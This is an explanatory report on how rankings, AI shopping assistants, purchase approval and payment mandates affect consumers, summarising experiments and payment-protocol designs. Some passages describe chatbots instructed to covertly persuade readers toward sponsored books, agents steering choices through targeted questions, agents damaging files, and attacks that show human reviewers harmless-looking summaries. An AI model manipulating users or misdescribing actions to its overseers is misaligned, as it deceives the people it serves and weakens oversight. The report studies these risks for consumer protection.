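People had some sense of which algorithm was better, but what they paid was only weakly related to how much it helped them. Their measured gains, the time they saved and the order in which they saw the algorithms together explained only about 3% of the variation in payments. A strictly money-maximising participant would have paid nothing, because the better algorithm was never worth its price in this experiment.

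Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers, though some platforms might be able to charge for better recommendations. Participants had to judge the algorithms from ten rounds of experience with each. A plain description of what each one optimised might have helped, and Schleef suggests testing this next. Real shopping would be harder, because products differ in far more than their chances of three payouts.

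### When an adviser replaces the list

A ranked list influences people mainly through what they see first, while a conversational assistant can also give them reasons to prefer one product. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared these formats in two experiments with 2,012 US adults who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular Kindle titles, expecting to receive it afterwards.

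The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books that each person saw as sponsored. If promotion had no effect, people would therefore choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. There were five conditions:

- **Search with placement:** sponsored books took the first two of the ten places on each page of results.
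- **Chat with placement:** the chatbot showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and neutral descriptions of them all.
- **Chat with persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored book and not to reveal that it was doing so.
- **Chat with disclosed persuasion:** the chatbot still tried to persuade people, but they received a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books.
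- **Chat with subtle persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without arousing suspicion.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books it had favoured. The last column shows how many of the books they named were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Accuracy in identifying sponsored books |
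|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | **61.2%** | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chat with disclosed persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chat with subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Switching from search to chat did not by itself significantly change the share of participants who chose a sponsored book, but instructing the chatbot to persuade raised that share by 34 percentage points. The results were similar for all five models. Participants made the final choice in every condition, so they had the same formal control even though some systems influenced them much more than others.

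Position mattered much less here than in the headphone experiment, where the rankings determined which 15 of 432 products appeared on the first page. This was probably because the sponsored book in the chat conditions appeared beside four others that also fitted the request, so moving it to the front gave it little extra exposure.

#### How the chatbots persuaded people

The chatbots praised sponsored books much more enthusiastically and often tied them to the reader's stated tastes. In the main persuasion condition, their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. They rarely made claims that the catalogue showed to be false.

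The chatbots also talked down the alternatives. People were more likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats about the other books or described them flatly. These two tactics predicted that choice better than any form of praise did. But Salvi and colleagues didn't assign the tactics at random, so some conversations may have made the chatbot more likely to use them and the person more willing to follow its advice.

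This kind of influence is hard to spot from a single conversation. A reader who gets one lively description and four dull ones may reasonably conclude that the book with the lively description is more interesting. Most participants noticed no bias, but those in the main persuasion condition who did were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured.

Subtle persuasion was less effective but harder to detect. People still chose a sponsored book at twice the 20% rate expected by chance, but they were not significantly more likely to report bias than with ordinary search results.

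#### What the warning and labels changed

The warning and labels together reduced the share of participants choosing a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant change. They may still have had a useful effect, because the margin of error includes a reduction of up to 15 percentage points, but even a 15-point reduction would have left the chatbot with a large influence.

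Disclosure made people more likely to notice bias, but most still reported none. Some may have seen the labels without regarding the chatbot as biased. Salvi and colleagues suggest that a label shows people which product is sponsored but doesn't help them recognise the chatbot's arguments for it as advertising. They consider labels necessary but not enough, and propose separating recommendations from commercial goals or restricting the persuasive techniques shopping assistants may use.

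#### Whether people regretted their choices

To find out how much participants valued their books, the researchers offered them $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbots had really convinced participants. It could also mean that the sponsored books were about as good as the others, which is likely because the researchers chose them at random from lists of popular titles. In that case, the persuasion moved sales from one author to another and did readers little harm. A shop that promoted overpriced or inferior products could do its customers more harm.

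The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each persuasion condition and by an insignificant 1.2 points in the search condition. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels, so they seem to have learned something from the full explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

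#### How far the results apply outside the experiment

The chatbots had unusually forceful instructions to make persuasion their main objective and "strongly nudge" people towards sponsored books. A commercial assistant might have less influence if its instructions were milder, or more if the advertiser promoted the products that best suited each customer instead of a random selection. The experiment involved only cheap books and a single session, and participants had agreed not to look the books up elsewhere.

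Evidence from ordinary use shows smaller effects on a different measure. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) analysed browsing records and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini conversations that people had agreed to share. In the week after an assistant recommended a brand that the person hadn't recently searched for or visited, the share of people searching Google for the brand rose from 2.9% to 7.2%, and the share viewing one of its products at a retailer rose from 0.8% to 1.8%. Merely mentioning a brand had a much smaller effect. The order in which the assistant mentioned brands made no reliable difference, which fits the weak effect of placement in the book experiment.

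Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, which runs the tracking system, and they couldn't observe purchases. People may also have been about to look for the brand anyway, so they examined similar brands that the assistant hadn't named in the same answer, and found that interest in those barely rose. Their figures concern ordinary recommendations, so they don't measure how often a recommendation was commercially motivated.

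### Separating help from steering

Ranking can help shoppers because few people want to read 432 product descriptions, and an algorithm that accounts for a shopper's preferences can put suitable products at the top. In the headphone experiment, even the commercially focused ranking led more people to their best match than the random ranking did. About two-thirds of the people who missed their best match with the random ranking said they would switch to that product.

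The evidence that ranking saves time is weaker. In the headphone experiment, people spent about as long with the consumer-focused ranking as with the random one, and about ten seconds longer than with the commercially focused ranking. Human and Jones suggest that some struggled to find anything suitable while others enjoyed comparing good options, but they didn't test this. Schleef's participants took about 18 seconds per choice with either algorithm. But in an earlier experiment by Chen, Wu and Zhong, people chose between two lotteries faster and better with a recommendation than without one.

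Rankings can also affect prices. Eisfeld finds that Expedia tends to rank hotels lower when they charge more. In a simulation, this made hotels compete harder and lowered prices by an average of €1.89 compared with a random order. Personalised recommendations could have the opposite effect. In a model by Kaye, they match people with products they particularly like, which lets sellers raise prices and cancels out the benefit to consumers. The effect on shoppers may therefore depend on how strongly the ranking penalises high prices. In the commercially focused headphone ranking, that penalty was deliberately weakened.

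A platform does not always have to choose between serving its customers and increasing its revenue. Ghose, Ipeirotis and Li (2014), in *Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue*, found that ranking hotels by their value to consumers could significantly increase a search engine's revenue. Compiani (2023) used Expedia data to design a ranking and estimated that it would both leave consumers better off and earn more than Expedia's own. These results weaken the argument that platforms have to promote high-margin products, though a platform may still prefer to.

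A ranking can help and steer people at the same time, so researchers need a way to tell the two apart. Randomising the order, as Expedia did, separates the effect of position from that of quality, but it doesn't show whether the platform's usual order serves customers well. For that, researchers need an independent measure of what each person wants, such as the questionnaire in the headphone experiment or the risk test in Schleef's.

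Salvi and colleagues randomised which products were sponsored. If an assistant promotes a book and the reader buys it, the reader may have bought it because it was a good recommendation. Random sponsorship makes promoted and unpromoted books equally suitable on average, so any difference in how often people choose them must come from the promotion. This method measures how much promotion influences people, but not whether that influence harms them.

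*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) measures harm more directly, by separating cases where the sponsored product is the best option from cases where it isn't. It uses simulated shoppers with known preferences to study how a shopping agent can steer a choice through the questions it asks. The sponsored product was the best option in 16 of the 40 test cases. An AI model chose it in 40% of cases after a neutral question and in 70% after a question targeted in the sponsor's favour. The targeted question made the outcome worse in 12 cases and better in none, so the whole increase came from harmful steering. Real shoppers might respond differently, but researchers could use the same comparison with them.

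Steering is much harder to detect from outside the platform. Researchers can check whether the platform's own products rank higher than similar ones from other sellers. Reimers and Waldfogel showed with simulations that this comparison is unreliable when it relies only on the product features researchers can see. A platform's own detergent might rank first because the ranking gives weight to profit, or because customers like something about it that isn't in the data. The platform can tell whether the profit weight is responsible by rerunning the ranking with that weight set to zero and comparing the two lists.

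## Approving each purchase before it is made

With an approval step, the user accepts or refuses one purchase that an agent has prepared, instead of choosing from a ranked list. How much control this leaves in practice depends on what the approval screen shows and how carefully the user reads it.

### A purchase with ChatGPT Wallet

On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal AI agents, called dots, pay for things. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), it is the first wallet that requires a security check for every purchase and hides the user's card details from the agent. It is initially available to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US with an eligible US-issued card.

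Suppose a user who has already added a card asks for wireless headphones under $150. The purchase then goes through the following steps, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card*, and Radar Digital's *ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describe:

1. The agent searches for headphones, picks a pair and prepares the order.
2. The user reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the card.
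3. The user approves the purchase with a security check, such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan.
4. The payment network (American Express, Mastercard or Visa) issues a payment token. This is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and the charge goes to the real card behind it.
5. The approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.
6. The merchant accepts or declines the order.

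The security check makes it hard for a stranger, or the agent itself, to approve a purchase. The token hides the real card number from the agent and the shop, so neither can leak it. These safeguards don't affect whether the headphones are a good choice. The user keeps the card's usual protections for eligible disputes, such as a defective item.

An order may fail at checkout even after the user approves it. Shops have spent years tuning their fraud systems to stop automated checkout, and Pogorelec (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that they must now tell wanted bots from unwanted ones. Some companies exclude agents on purpose. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent and that United Airlines has announced its own restrictions.

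OpenAI had tried selling through ChatGPT before, with Instant Checkout, which it announced in late 2025 and withdrew in March 2026. *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reports that the feature was prone to errors and that its 4% fee put merchants off.

Neither OpenAI nor Visa expects users to approve every purchase forever. Visa's chief product officer, Jack Forestell, said in June 2026 that most agent purchases would need approval at first. OpenAI expects that users will "over time" be able to delegate purchases entirely by approving them in advance, within limits on spending, product categories or time periods.

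### What approval verifies

The review protects the user well against errors visible in the order itself, such as a second pair of headphones in the cart. The user can notice other errors only by comparing the order with something else, such as the original request or the products the agent rejected.

| What may have gone wrong | Do the merchant, items, total and card reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The agent ordered two pairs | Yes |
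| Delivery took the total over $150 | Yes |
| The agent selected the wrong card | Yes |
| The headphones lack a feature the user asked for | Only if the description is detailed and the user notices |
| The shop doesn't accept returns | Only if the screen includes the shop's terms |
| Another shop sells the same pair for $30 less | No |
| The agent rejected a better pair | No |
| A seller paid to promote this pair | Only if a label discloses it |

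Paid placement is particularly hard to spot on an approval screen, which shows only one product. Most participants in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment noticed no bias even when they could see five books. Constantin writes that OpenAI isn't taking a commission on Wallet purchases for now, which removes one reason for it to favour a product. But the agent may have found the headphones through a shop's sponsored listings.

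Users can also find it difficult to judge whether a purchase fits their request. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines asking an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. It books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that removes the checked bags. An approval step might well prevent the first mistake, because a flight booking normally includes the dates. The missing bags would be easier to overlook, since the user would have to notice an absence. Approving bookings one at a time also makes it hard to see how they fit together. The flights could look fine until the family discovers that the only affordable hotels left are far from the sea.

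An approval request can describe an action without revealing its consequences, as has already happened with coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 31 of them, the agent had asked for approval but showed the user a command instead of what the command would do to the files. For example, a command to run a set-up script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. A request to approve a cheap trial could likewise leave out the monthly charge that follows.

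The user also needs a reliable description of the purchase. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that keeping a human in the loop only helps if that person can see what is happening without relying on the agent. The agent's description could be wrong by mistake or because someone has manipulated the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on attacks that could show human reviewers harmless-looking summaries. A dishonest shop might try to make an agent describe refurbished headphones as new. A wallet that takes the product details directly from the shop's checkout avoids relying on the agent's description, though the shop could still lie.

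### Why people check less as an agent improves

Gal and Elkin-Koren wrote in 2017 that people stop checking search results once the search has proved reliable. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. People sometimes follow a wrong recommendation, for example by approving unsuitable headphones. They may also miss a problem, such as a fare that excludes bags, because the machine didn't flag it.

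People watch an unreliable machine fairly closely because they expect it to fail. As failures become rarer, they start to assume that the machine can manage alone and turn their attention to other tasks. Researchers have studied this problem for decades in aviation, shipping, driving and industrial control. It affects experts as well as novices, and training does little to prevent it. It also tends to get worse when people have other work to do, as someone approving a purchase between meetings often will.

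A more reliable agent can therefore leave its user with more bad purchases. Here are three hypothetical agents that each prepare 200 purchases a year. The error and catch rates are invented, but they reflect how people check less as an agent becomes more reliable.

| Agent | Wrong purchases prepared | Share the user catches | Wrong purchases that go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable (10% wrong) | 20 | 80% | 4 |
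| Fairly reliable (4% wrong) | 8 | 20% | 6.4 |
| Nearly perfect (0.5% wrong) | 1 | 0% | 1 |

A fairly reliable agent causes the most trouble because its user checks purchases less carefully while it still makes mistakes worth catching. Users stop checking a nearly perfect agent altogether, but it makes very few mistakes for them to miss.

#### An experiment with a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people review an agent's work. They asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, it contained a hidden error that the checks missed. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality,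 so a pass didn't guarantee correct code.

Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. This is worrying for approval steps because a purchase, like the code in these tasks, can contain a mistake that is easy to miss, even when the item, total and card are all in order.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. They probably spent some of the extra time fixing the error, so the difference doesn't show how much longer they looked for it. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden errors and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference. If shopping is similar, knowing about headphones may help a user more than having approved many purchases.

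Seeing a visible error seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a task with a visible error, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. These numbers are small. Some tasks were also much harder than others, but the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty.

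Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the last three, and their success with hidden errors rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of this improvement. A shopping agent could offer similar feedback by reminding users which approved purchases they later returned.

#### Lower rates in other experiments

Other experiments have found automation bias much less often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts changed their minds about whether a sample was above or below 25%. The AI system's advice corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and led an expert to abandon a correct judgement in the other 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure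 didn't make this more common, though it did make the resulting estimates less accurate.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants first identified something themselves, then received a recommendation and could change their answer. One group switched to a wrong recommendation at a rate of 3.9%, and the other at a rate of 9.0%.

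These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 61% of hidden errors that participants failed to fix in the coding experiment. The pathology figure includes assessments where the AI system was right, while the coding figure covers only tasks that contained an error. The medical experts had also made their own estimates before seeing the advice. Someone who asks an agent to find headphones usually hasn't chosen a pair first, so they have no earlier judgement to compare with the agent's.

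Who takes part in an experiment also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that resembled their normal work, as they did in all four studies that found none. Shoppers know what they want and are spending their own money, so they may do better than the online workers, but they have little reason to concentrate on a small purchase such as a $12 bottle of detergent.

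#### Effort and approval fatigue

People may also accept a poor suggestion because correcting it is a nuisance. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. A wallet can easily make rejecting a purchase harder than approving it. Approving the headphones takes a fingerprint, while rejecting them means explaining what is wrong or starting the search again.

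Repeated requests can cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both identify this as a serious weakness of human oversight. Some users of coding agents turn approval off completely to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. This figure doesn't show how risky the setting is, because people don't file reports when it works.

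Shoppers face far fewer requests, since 200 purchases a year is about four a week. Fatigue may therefore be less of a problem for them than growing trust. One of the 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

### What checking 200 purchases is worth

Sometimes checking less is a sensible decision. The value of checking one purchase depends on three things:

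value of a check = chance the purchase is wrong × chance of catching the error × money saved by catching it

Suppose an agent prepares 200 purchases a year and 4% of them, or eight, are wrong. Each error costs the user $30 on average if it goes through. A user who spends a minute on each approval catches 80% of the errors, while one who spends five seconds catches 20%.

| | Careful user | Hurried user |
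|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Losses avoided | $192 | $48 |
| Losses that remain | $48 | $192 |
| Time spent in a year | 3 hours 20 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Losses avoided per hour | $58 | $173 |

The hurried user gets more for each hour of checking but loses $144 more over the year. Avoiding that loss would take about three more hours, a return of around $47 an hour, which many people would consider worthwhile.

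Extra care becomes less worthwhile if the agent improves or mistakes cost less. If only 1% of purchases are wrong, it saves $36 a year, or about $12 an hour. If the error rate stays at 4% but free returns reduce the cost of each mistake to $5, it saves only $24 a year. A user who stops reading the details at that point may have a better use for the time.

The careful user's 80% is also possible only if most errors are visible. If half of them involve something the screen doesn't show, such as a lower price at another shop, even a perfectly attentive user can catch only half. Reading for longer won't reveal these errors, so the supplier would have to provide more information.

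Users may also misjudge how reliable their agent is. If they learn about errors only by catching them before payment, the careful user will reject 3.2% of purchases and the hurried user 0.8%. The hurried user could easily conclude that the agent makes a quarter as many mistakes as the careful user thinks it does, although both have the same agent. Some mistakes become obvious when the parcel arrives, but a user may never notice having overpaid for headphones that work well.

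Companies may use a history of approvals to justify removing the approval step. Forestell imagined a user approving purchases a thousand times, after which the agent asks, "Do you want me to just not check?" A thousand approvals would be good evidence of the agent's judgement if the user had examined each purchase, but if most were quick taps, they would reflect the user's habits more than the agent's judgement.

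### Whether approval defeats the purpose of an agent

Wagman argues that requiring approval for every purchase is a safeguard that won't last and shouldn't. Wagman calls software that always needs approval "a faster checkout button, not an agent", and argues that users should instead give instructions in advance about what the agent may do, then let it act.

Wagman is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and the founder of Integria AI. The article predicts that companies able to solve the problems of delegated spending will define the new market, and a founder in the industry may profit if that market grows. This possible interest is a reason to look closely at how much work approval leaves to the user, though not to dismiss the argument.

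For some purchases, approval leaves the user little to do. Someone might spend an hour reading reviews and comparing prices to find good headphones. If an agent does this and the user approves the result in a minute, the agent has saved the user 59 minutes and done much more than a checkout button does. The greater concern is that the user can't check most of that work in a minute.

Wagman's argument is much stronger for detergent. A repeat order takes perhaps a minute by hand, so an approval that takes nearly as long removes most of the benefit. Waiting for approval can also make the agent miss a brief price drop, and a user who has to stay available for requests hasn't really handed over the task.

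But even Wagman's article recommends that instructions to an agent include conditions for consulting the user, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", which requires approval for one class of purchases. The disagreement is therefore mainly about which purchases need approval and how an agent can recognise them.

### Keeping approval for costly, unusual or irreversible purchases

A few expensive purchases can account for most of the money at risk. Suppose that 190 of the 200 purchases in the earlier example would each lose the user $10 if they went wrong, and the other ten would each lose $410. The average loss from a wrong purchase is still $30, and 4% of each group are wrong.

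| What the user does | Time spent in a year | Losses avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Checks all 200 carefully | 3 hours 20 minutes | $192 |
| Glances at all 200 | 17 minutes | $48 |
| Checks only the ten costly purchases carefully | 10 minutes | $131 |

Checking only the costly purchases avoids about two-thirds of the losses that checking everything would, in a twentieth of the time, and avoids far more than glancing at all 200. These savings assume that the user still catches 80% of the errors in the ten costly purchases. A user who only glanced at those ten would save just $33. Rarer requests might get more attention, but people in the coding experiment missed errors even when they had only a few tasks to review.

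It makes sense to require approval for unfamiliar purchases as well as expensive ones. An agent has less evidence about what a user wants when it buys something for the first time, so a new brand, shop or type of product deserves more scrutiny than a fourth identical order.

Approval also matters more when a purchase can't be undone. If returns are free, the user can try the headphones on arrival and learn what a screen can't show, such as how they sound. The user has to catch mistakes in a non-refundable flight booking before paying, but that may be easier because dates, airports and baggage allowances can be checked on a screen.

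Some users of AI agents seem to be moving towards selective oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users more often approve actions automatically but also interrupt agents more. The agents check in with users more as tasks become more complex. These users may have learned where to direct their attention, although the pattern doesn't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

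When an agent does ask for approval, it can let the user change the purchase as well as accept or reject it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building AI agents, lets a developer require either a simple confirmation or a "return of control", in which a person can change the details or add information before the agent continues. A shopping agent could use the second option to let the user swap the headphones for another pair on its shortlist, which would make correcting a bad choice almost as easy as accepting it. For a holiday, it could ask the family to review the flights, bags and hotel together before booking any of them, while they could still change all three.

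Selective approval depends on identifying which purchases need it. Visa plans to offer spending limits, required approval steps and lists of approved merchants. A payment network can apply a spending limit without relying on the agent's judgement, because every payment includes an amount. But the payment may not show whether a fare is refundable or whether a trial will renew at a higher price, so the user may have to rely on the agent or the merchant to recognise that such a purchase needs approval.

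## Standing instructions and automatic payment

Under a standing instruction, software applies the user's conditions to products and prices that the user hasn't seen. This saves more time than approving each order, but a mistake in the instruction can repeat with every purchase.

### From bills to detergent

Many people first handed over regular payments when they stopped posting cheques for their bills. According to Consumer Decoded's *You've Been Using Agent-Like Capabilities for Decades*, the US bank Wells Fargo introduced online bill payment in 1995, but only 13% of internet users had taken it up by 1998. Customers worried about late payments and wanted to keep control to avoid overdrafts. They grew more comfortable after trying the service on low-stakes bills, and most US consumers now pay bills online.

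Automatic bill payment leaves software little to choose. With an electricity bill, for example, the customer has already picked the company and owes whatever the bill comes to. With a subscription, the customer has also already chosen the product and the seller, and the software repeats the order on a schedule.

Devices can reorder supplies based on a measurement, such as the number of washes, instead of a schedule. Amazon's Dash buttons did not do this, because somebody had to press the button for each order. They had a small, loyal group of users, but Amazon eventually discontinued them. In 2015, Samsung and IBM showed a washing machine that could reorder supplies without a button press. Gal and Elkin-Koren wrote that consumers could already buy it, but the technology is described as a proof of concept in the news report they cite, so it may have been more of a demonstration than a service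 that many households used.

### The parts of a standing instruction

A household that wants an agent to choose its detergent as well as order it might write:

> When five pods remain, order one pack of fragrance-free pods from Shop A or Shop B. Spend no more than $15 an order, including delivery, and no more than $120 a year. Ask us before buying a brand we haven't used or a pack we can't return. Tell us what you have picked, then wait 24 hours before paying. Stop after 12 months, or as soon as we switch this off.

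This short paragraph has nine parts, and leaving out any of them creates a different problem.

| Part | In the detergent instruction | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Five pods remain | The agent orders too early or too late |
| Product scope | One pack of fragrance-free pods | The agent buys scented liquid |
| Price and spending limits | $15 an order, $120 a year | The agent buys expensive packs, or cheap ones too often |
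| Permitted sellers | Shop A or Shop B | The agent pays an unreliable shop |
| Expiry | 12 months | Orders continue after the household's needs change |
| Conditions for asking the user | A new brand or no returns | The agent settles unusual cases by itself |
| Notice | A message about the chosen pack | The household learns of a mistake when the parcel arrives |
| Cancellation window | 24 hours before payment | The household has to return a pack it doesn't want |
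| Revocation | A switch that stops future orders | The household has to wait for the instruction to expire or block its card |

A limit on each order doesn't control total spending. An agent could buy a $15 pack every day without exceeding the $15 limit, and would spend $5,475 in a year. The yearly limit stops it after eight packs at that price.

Spending limits also do little to control what an agent buys. Gal and Elkin-Koren give the example of the Random Darknet Shopper, a bot that two artists built.

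For a 2015 exhibition in Switzerland, artists gave a shopping bot $100 a week to spend on anonymous online black markets. The purchases sent to them included ten ecstasy pills, a fake Louis Vuitton handbag and a baseball cap with a hidden camera. The authorities seized the exhibits after the show closed.

Even an ordinary instruction can leave many choices to an agent. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) notes that someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget, but not every choice the agent makes within it. The Legal Context Protocol, an open standard, records the terms an agent accepts and halts higher-risk choices until a person approves them.

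### Two orders that miss the purpose

Even the nine-part detergent instruction permits purchases that the household wouldn't want.

Shop A sells 12 pods of the household's usual brand for $14.40 and 60 pods for $18. The household set a $15 limit to save money, but the limit rules out the larger pack. The agent therefore buys the smaller one, and the household pays $1.20 a wash instead of $0.30.

Someone buys a large box of detergent pods at the supermarket on Saturday and forgets to update the pod count. On Monday the recorded count falls to five, and the agent orders another pack. The product, price and seller all meet the conditions, but the household already has months of detergent.

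The household could prevent the small-pack problem by replacing the $15 limit with a maximum price per wash. Rules about products and prices wouldn't prevent the duplicate, because nothing is wrong with the pack itself. The agent lacks a fact that the household knows, so the best protection is to notify the household in time to cancel the order.

### Cancellation windows and notices

A cancellation window works only if the user sees the notice in time and recognises the mistake:

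chance of stopping a wrong order = chance of reading the notice in time × chance of spotting the mistake

Suppose an agent picks 12 orders a year and two of them are wrong. The household reads 75% of notices in time and spots 60% of the mistakes in those it reads, so it has a 45% chance of stopping each wrong order. On average, 1.1 of the two wrong orders go through.

An approval step would let fewer mistakes through, even if the household checked no more of its orders. Unchecked orders would wait, and only 0.6 wrong orders would go through on average. But a quarter of the good orders would wait too, and the household might run out of detergent. A cancellation window is therefore better when a missed purchase causes more trouble than an occasional wrong one.

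The cancellation window also protects a household more if it closes before payment, because the household can then cancel without having to seek a refund.

A notice that arrives after the purchase can still limit repeated mistakes. If each of eight orders a year costs $3 too much, a household that catches the error after the first order can change the instruction and lose $3 instead of $24. It may also be able to return the first pack. The notice helps much less with a single large purchase, such as a non-refundable flight.

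Some purchases can't wait for a cancellation window. The documentation for Google's Agent Payments Protocol gives the example of buying two concert tickets near the main stage, for up to $1,000, as soon as they become available. With a 24-hour delay, the user could easily miss the tickets. The user has to write the instruction more carefully instead, for example by naming the date and the acceptable seats.

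### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

A shop that receives an order from an agent needs a way to tell whether the user permitted the order. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which is meant to provide evidence of that permission. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 companies supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal.

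In April 2026, Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* also announced version 0.2, which added payments without the user present. This version replaced the original intent, cart and payment mandates, so older descriptions of AP2 use different names.

A mandate is a signed digital record of what a user has authorised a purchasing agent to buy or pay. The signature shows who issued the record and reveals any later changes. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, defines two types, a Checkout Mandate for what the agent may buy and a Payment Mandate for how it may pay.

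Each type of mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a future purchase, while a closed one authorises a specific basket or payment.

| Mandate | What it authorises | Who signs if the user is present | Who signs if the user is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Any basket that meets the conditions | Not needed | The user |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | One specific basket | The user | The agent |
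| Open Payment Mandate | Any payment within the limits | Not needed | The user |
| Closed Payment Mandate | One specific payment | The user | The agent |

The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the Payment Mandate before releasing the means to pay. The payment network and the merchant's payment processor may check it too.

#### With the user present

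If someone in the household is available to approve the detergent, the purchase goes through these steps:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of its contents and price.
2. The agent drafts a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate for that basket.
3. A "trusted surface" shows both drafts to the user. This is a screen that runs on conventional code instead of a language model, so the agent can't alter what it displays.
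4. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the two closed mandates.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop checks that the basket still matches and starts the payment.
7. The payment processor checks the payment, and the agent receives signed receipts.

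#### With the user absent

If the household wants the agent to buy detergent later, it approves the conditions instead of the basket:

1. The agent tells the user what it understands the task to be and drafts two open mandates.
2. The trusted surface shows the conditions to the user, who approves them. It then signs the open mandates, which include a key that ties them to this agent.
3. The user leaves. When the pods run low, the agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of it.
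4. The agent signs closed mandates for that basket with its own key.
5. The credential provider receives the open and closed Payment Mandates. It issues a token only if the payment falls within the user's limits.
6. The shop receives the token along with the open and closed Checkout Mandates, and checks the basket against the user's conditions.
7. The payment and receipts follow as before.

If a shop can't confirm that an order meets the conditions, it can ask the user to approve the order directly. This turns the transaction into a purchase with the user present.

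Under AP2, "signed by the user" can also mean that the company supplying the agent signed on the user's behalf, after obtaining consent through its own trusted surface. The company must keep the signing key away from the agent, but shops and payment companies have to trust that the company asked the user.

### What a mandate can enforce

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines standard conditions for products, quantities, sellers, amounts, total budgets, dates and how often the agent can buy. These cover much of the detergent instruction, but some parts have to be translated into those conditions.

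The standard product condition is a list of specific items, so the agent would have to turn "fragrance-free pods" into a list of acceptable packs for the household to approve. A careful reader might notice the 12-pod pack on that list and remove it, but someone who skimmed it would approve a mistake that could affect every order. This makes automation bias more harmful here than on a screen for a single purchase.

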